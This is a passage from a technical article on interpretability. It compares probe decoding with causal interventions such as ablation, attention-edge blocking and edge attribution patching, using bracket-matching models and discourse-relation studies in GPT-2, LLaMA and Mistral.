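Here $h$ is a residual stream vector and $P$ projects it onto those directions. If the only direction is (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, the researchers removed more and more of the 64 dimensions in the basic version and compared the damage with that from random directions:

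| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The first few distance directions seem to matter even less than directions picked at random.

The attention pattern gave a very different result. In the harder versions, the second layer's head put over 98 percent of its attention on the matching open bracket. Blocking that edge lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random edge. A random edge is a weak control because it usually has almost no weight, but the 0.967 drop is so large that this matters little.

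The head probably does use depth or distance to find the matching bracket, after which the model no longer needs them. The probes read the stream after the last layer, and Sharma and colleagues apparently removed the probes' directions there too, after the head had already attended to the bracket. When they instead removed the directions from the head's queries and keys, the weight on the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. Some of that drop may be general damage, since they didn't compare it with the effect of removing random directions.

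### Why the pattern was a good guide to brackets

The task is unusually well suited to studying attention patterns because the right answer depends on one earlier token, and a single head has to fetch it. No other head in that layer can take over if the edge is blocked. Copying vectors between runs with different open brackets showed that the position making the prediction had no usable information about the kind of bracket before the second attention layer.

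A similar test with English sentences had the same advantages. The researchers trained models of the same size to make a verb agree with its subject across up to three distracting phrases. Blocking the edge from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four models. The fourth also used the first layer, and it failed when they blocked the edge in both layers.

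Even for brackets, a model can be accurate without such a clear attention pattern. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to at least 97 percent accuracy, and most didn't attend mainly to the matching bracket. They also proved that a head that spreads its attention evenly can support perfect predictions if matched pairs cancel out.

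Suppose the text so far is "( [ ]" and the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0.33, 0), which leaves only the round bracket, the one still open. If several brackets are open, a later MLP layer can pick out the deepest. The weights are the same for every text of this length, so a probe of this head's pattern could not reveal which bracket is open. Blocking the edge to "(" would still make the result wrong, but so would blocking the edge to "[", which has already closed, because nothing would then cancel "]".

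Discourse lacks most of the features that made the bracket pattern easy to interpret. After "Bob is hungry, so", the next clause depends on the connective, on "hungry" and on general knowledge about food, rather than on one matching token. Information about hunger can reach "so" through the comma, and a large model has many heads that could compensate for a missing edge. Nobody has an exact list of the intermediate quantities a model must compute for discourse. Sharma and colleagues expect a smaller gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses in tasks that combine several pieces of information.

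### Discursive circuits

Miao and Kan directly tested whether models use discourse information by having a model choose between two endings, as in the example of Bob and the canteen. The prompt lists both endings before the unfinished sentence. They took real examples of 13 discourse relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text, and paired each original connective with five others. For instance, "so" could become "because", "however" or "for example". GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings.

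They then looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that make the choice depend on the connective. Their method divides the model into attention heads and MLP layers, and treats each link from an earlier component to a later one as an edge. Below, "connection" means such a link, while "attention edge" still means a link between positions.

Let $L$ be the logit of the ending that fits "so" minus the logit of the ending that fits "but". The effect of a connection $e$ is how much $L$ changes when the experimenter runs the model on "but" and copies in what passed along $e$ in the run on "so":

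$$g(e) = L(\text{but run, with } e \text{ from so run}) - L(\text{but run})$$

Measuring this for every connection would require a separate run for each. *Edge attribution patching* instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which made the search about a thousand times faster. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$g(e) \approx \left(z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}\right) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

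where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in each run and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input of $v$, taken in the run on "but". If $u$ outputs (2, 1) after "so" and (1, 1.5) after "but", and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), the estimated effect is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scores every connection this way and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. If $L$ measures how far the output has moved from the unmodified run, it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero and every connection gets a score of zero. Using a difference between two logits as $L$ avoids this. The estimate also assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, which can fail badly when a softmax is involved, as in the earlier example where a digit took attention away from an 8.

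### How much 200 connections restore

Miao and Kan measured success as *faithfulness*, the logit difference after patching divided by the full model's logit difference on the original sentence. Averaged over the task, the right ending's logit was higher than the other's by 7.07 with the original connective and by 6.59 with the replacement. Faithfulness therefore starts at about −93 percent, because the unpatched model gives the other ending the higher logit. At zero, the two endings have equal logits, and at 100 percent, the original ending leads by as much as it does in the full model on the original sentence.

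Patching about 200 connections, or 0.2 percent of the total, raised faithfulness to around 90 percent. Patching up to 200 randomly selected connections had almost no effect, and random selections only began to help above 1,000. So the connective influences the choice through a small and fairly specific part of the model.

Those 200 connections may not be able to do the task alone, because the method only finds what changes with the connective. The rest of the model keeps running during the test, and most of what it computes is the same in both runs. The prompts differ only in the connective, which comes last, so the causal mask guarantees identical states at every earlier position. If a head copies the same information about hunger to "so" and to "but", the difference $z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}$ is zero and the connection gets no score, even if the model couldn't choose an ending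 without it.

Miao and Kan's second baseline was the circuit for supplying the right name in the Mary-and-John task, which they had also found. Patching that circuit in the discourse task raised faithfulness to about 50 percent. On their scale, this means the model prefers the original ending on average, at half the full strength. Choosing an ending evidently relies partly on general mechanisms for picking something out of the context, not only on discourse information. For conjunction ("and") and equivalence ("in other words"), the names circuit did about as well as the discourse circuits or better. The discourse circuits had a larger advantage for contrasts and causes.

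The circuits for different relations also shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. Within the newspaper data, overlap between two circuits didn't predict how well one worked for the other's relation (correlation −0.007). The shared connections may handle discourse in general, or just the format of choosing between two endings.

### Other annotation schemes

Miao and Kan tested whether the newspaper circuits transfer to three other collections. The first uses the same labels on other kinds of text. The second uses labels from Rhetorical Structure Theory, and the third uses labels from Segmented Discourse Representation Theory on chats between players of the board game Catan. Miao and Kan matched the labels by hand, for example mapping 17 relations from Rhetorical Structure Theory to nine of the newspaper labels.

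With about 200 connections, the newspaper circuits performed nearly as well as circuits found on each collection itself. They did worst on the game chats, where faithfulness was only 50 percent at 100 connections. Errors there included sentences with no subject and exclamations such as "yay", both of which are rare in newspapers.

This agrees with Eichin and colleagues' finding that one set of labels works across schemes, and adds evidence from interventions. But all the data had the same format, GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings for every collection, and the experiments used only one model. A circuit that mainly handled the format would also transfer.

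### Attention heads and MLP layers in the circuits

If attention does most of the work of relating clauses, one might expect most of the 200 connections to involve heads. Miao and Kan give no such breakdown, but the architecture shows what to expect by chance. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and one MLP layer. If we count the embedding, every head, every MLP layer and the output as one component each, there are 80,965 possible connections:

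| Connections | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a head at one end or both | 80,640 | 99.6% |
| With an MLP layer at one end or both | 9,540 | 11.8% |
| With no head at either end | 325 | 0.4% |

(The first two rows overlap because a connection can have a head at one end and an MLP layer at the other.) Even a random circuit would therefore involve heads in almost every connection, so a high share would mean little.

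The examples in the paper suggest that MLP layers are heavily overrepresented. Miao and Kan looked at cases where the newspaper circuit failed on game chats and listed four connections that it lacked but the chats' own circuit had. Only one links two heads. The others run from the embedding to the first MLP layer and between later MLP layers. These examples were selected from a comparison of the top 30 connections, so they can't reliably show what share of connections lack a head. But 30 connections picked at random would include at least one without a head only about 11 percent of the time, and would almost never include three.

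A connection between two MLP layers stays within each position, so it can't show where information came from. Even a connection that ends at a head doesn't show which earlier token the head attended to, because the method treats the head as one component across all positions.

### Limits of the task

GPT-2 medium couldn't do the task at first. After training that only taught it the format, it chose the right ending 46 percent of the time with the original connective and 58 percent with the replacement (chance is 50 percent). Miao and Kan then fine-tuned it on other examples of the task, which raised both figures to 80 percent. So the circuits may show what the model learned from fine-tuning more than how it handled discourse before. GPT-2 large gave similar results after the same training, with fewer connections.

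The machine-written endings are another concern. One of the researchers checked 40 of them and found them all valid, and a small set of human-written endings gave similar curves. But the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to make the relation obvious, for example by using negation or a contrastive signal after a contrastive connective. A model could then learn to match "but" with an ending that contains "not", without relating the ending to the first clause. The circuits overlap with those the researchers found for negation and synonyms, but that could equally be because real discourse depends on such cues.

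Miao and Kan also tested pairs with no connective, such as "Girls like math" followed by "Boys like sports". They overwrote connections in each circuit with values from an unrelated sentence and measured how many it took to shift the output towards completing that sentence. It took about 50 for the comparison circuits and about 100 for the equivalence circuits, while overwriting the conjunction circuits had little effect. They took this as evidence that the model tends to read such pairs as contrasts. But overwriting a connection removes everything it carried, including the topic of the sentence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the discourse relation.

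### Causation and antithesis in larger models

A second study, *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, July 2026), intervened on discourse in larger models without fine-tuning them for the task. It used the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable", as in "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam." Replacing "so" with "yet" changes the answer from "able" to "unable". Linguists call a contrast between parallel clauses, as in the "yet" version, *antithesis*.

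The connective alone isn't enough to determine the answer, because the first clause can reverse it:

| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

This has the same structure as the earlier example with "hungry" and "full". Without any examples in the prompt, LLaMA's F1 score was 0.96 and Mistral's was 0.80. Most of the interventions used prompts with four solved examples.

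Bhattacharyya and Wein copied internal values between two sentences that differed in the connective, or in whether the first clause was negated. They measured the effect by

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

where $LD$ is the difference between the logits for the two answers. The base sentence receives the copied value and the source sentence supplies it. The result is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it moves the logits all the way to the source's. Suppose the difference is 4 in the base run, −4 in the source run and −2 after patching. Then the copy has moved it three quarters of the way.

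Copying the output of an attention layer changed the answer in some early to middle layers when done at "so" or "yet", and in somewhat later middle layers when done at the last token of the prompt. Copying a whole layer's output at the last token had little effect in the lower layers of LLaMA, but began to switch the answer at around layer 15 of 32. By then, the last position had evidently received the information needed for the answer from the rest of the sentence. Copying the complete vector after the last layer must switch the answer, since the prediction depends on nothing else, so the informative result is how early the copy begins to work.

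Copying the output of an MLP layer changed little at either position. This supports the view that attention carries the decisive information, but it doesn't rule out an important role for MLP layers, because the experiment changed one layer at a time and several MLP layers may jointly combine the connective with the first clause. The finding also differs from the examples of MLP connections in GPT-2, though the model, task and method of intervention differ too.

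### Decoding and use in the same model

Bhattacharyya and Wein also trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, so we can roughly compare what probes decode with what the model uses. At the connective, the best heads for predicting "able" or "unable" were mostly in layers 8 to 16, but two heads in layer 3 were almost perfect. Interventions at the connective also worked in the early to middle layers, so the two methods roughly agree there. The early heads may only encode which connective is present, which is enough to predict the answer if the first clauses are all positive.

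At the last token, probes could predict the answer from most heads after layer 11, including many in the upper layers, but copying attention outputs in the upper layers no longer switched the answer. The information is still present there, but a single late attention layer seems to add little that the residual stream doesn't already contain. Similarly, in the bracket models, a probe could decode depth after the model had finished using it.

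The study used only 30 sentences for testing and 130 for training the probes, all in English and generated by ChatGPT from one pattern. The important connections also depended heavily on the prompt. Of the top 1,000 that edge attribution patching found, 51 percent were the same with and without solved examples, and this fell to 34 percent when the first clause had a negative verb. Changing the kind of verb but not the prompt format preserved more of them, 61 percent without solved examples and 79 percent with two. So changing the format can alter a circuit more than changing the meaning of the first clause does.

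### Comparing the locations

Eichin and colleagues measured where discourse relations are easiest to decode, while the two intervention studies looked for where the relation affects a choice. Layer numbers are easier to compare as fractions of a model's depth:

| Study | Model | Location | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichin and colleagues | Aya-23-35B | Probe accuracy levels off | 10–15 of 40 | 25–38% |
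| Eichin and colleagues | Aya-23-35B | Adversative relations easiest to decode | 10–20 of 40 | 25–50% |
| Miao and Kan | GPT-2 medium | Connections found only in discourse circuits, start | 8–16 of 24 | 33–67% |
| Miao and Kan | GPT-2 medium | The same connections, end | 10–20 of 24 | 42–83% |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | LLaMA 3 8B | Best probes at the connective | 8–16 of 32 | 25–50% |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | LLaMA 3 8B | Copy at the last token starts to switch the answer | about 15 of 32 | 47% |

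All three studies point to the middle of the network and suggest that the first few layers do more general work. In GPT-2, for instance, the connections in the lowest layers also appeared in circuits for features such as negation and coreference.

This agreement is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the ranges together cover more than half the depth of a network. Layer 15 may also not be specific to discourse. In Yan's addition experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also had the information it needed at the last position from layer 17 onward. This model may generally collect the information it needs for an answer in its middle layers.

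The tasks also use discourse differently. Eichin and colleagues gave the models finished text and used features that include attention from the second clause back to the first. In Miao and Kan's task, the model has to choose an ending right after the connective, when the second clause appears only as an option in the prompt. In Bhattacharyya and Wein's task, the gap comes partway through the second clause, and the model fills it at the end of a prompt with instructions. A head that helps the model choose "canteen" may not be one whose attention pattern changes once the model can read the clause about the canteen. Even if the tasks were identical, layer 12 of one model would not correspond to a fixed layer in another.

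### An experiment on one model

Comparing the two methods directly would require using the same model and the same texts for both. Llama 3.1 8B would be a reasonable choice, since Eichin and colleagues have already probed it and a closely related model can fill in "able" and "unable" without fine-tuning.

The texts should come in sets like the three first clauses above, so that neither clause is enough to determine the answer on its own, and nor is the connective. Some texts should have no connective, and the lengths of the spans and the distances between them should be similar across relations. A probe trained on these texts would also need a control task.

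The causal part of the experiment would have to identify attention edges between particular positions. Standard edge attribution patching can't do this because it treats each head as one component. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every head a separate node at each position. It scores an edge between two positions by replacing the key or value at the earlier position, or the query at the later one, recomputing the head's output, and estimating how much the change would affect the answer. Researchers could then check the highest-scoring edges with real interventions.

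Two of these interventions would separate the effect of a head's attention weights from the effect of its values. One would copy the weights from the "so" run into the "but" run and leave the values unchanged, and the other would do the reverse. If only the copied values change the answer, the relation affects the prediction through the head's values, not its attention pattern. Because the two runs are identical before the connective, the test that copies values would also need pairs that differ in the first clause.

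The main result would be two numbers for each head, measured on the same examples. The first is how much accuracy the probe loses when it is retrained without that head's features. The second is how much the model's preference for the right ending changes when the head's pattern is copied from the other run. Suppose removing head A's features lowers the probe's accuracy by 3 points and copying its pattern changes the preference by 0.01, while the figures for head B are 0.1 points and 0.8. The probe would then be relying on A and the model on B. Other heads may carry the same information as A, so removing groups of heads would better measure what the probe depends on, as blocking groups does for the model.

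The experiment should also compare the probe's errors with the model's. If the probe mislabels a relation as a contrast in the same sentences that the model wrongly continues as if they contained one, both may depend on the same internal signal. If the probe labels the relation correctly whenever the model picks the wrong ending, the model may have the information but not use it.
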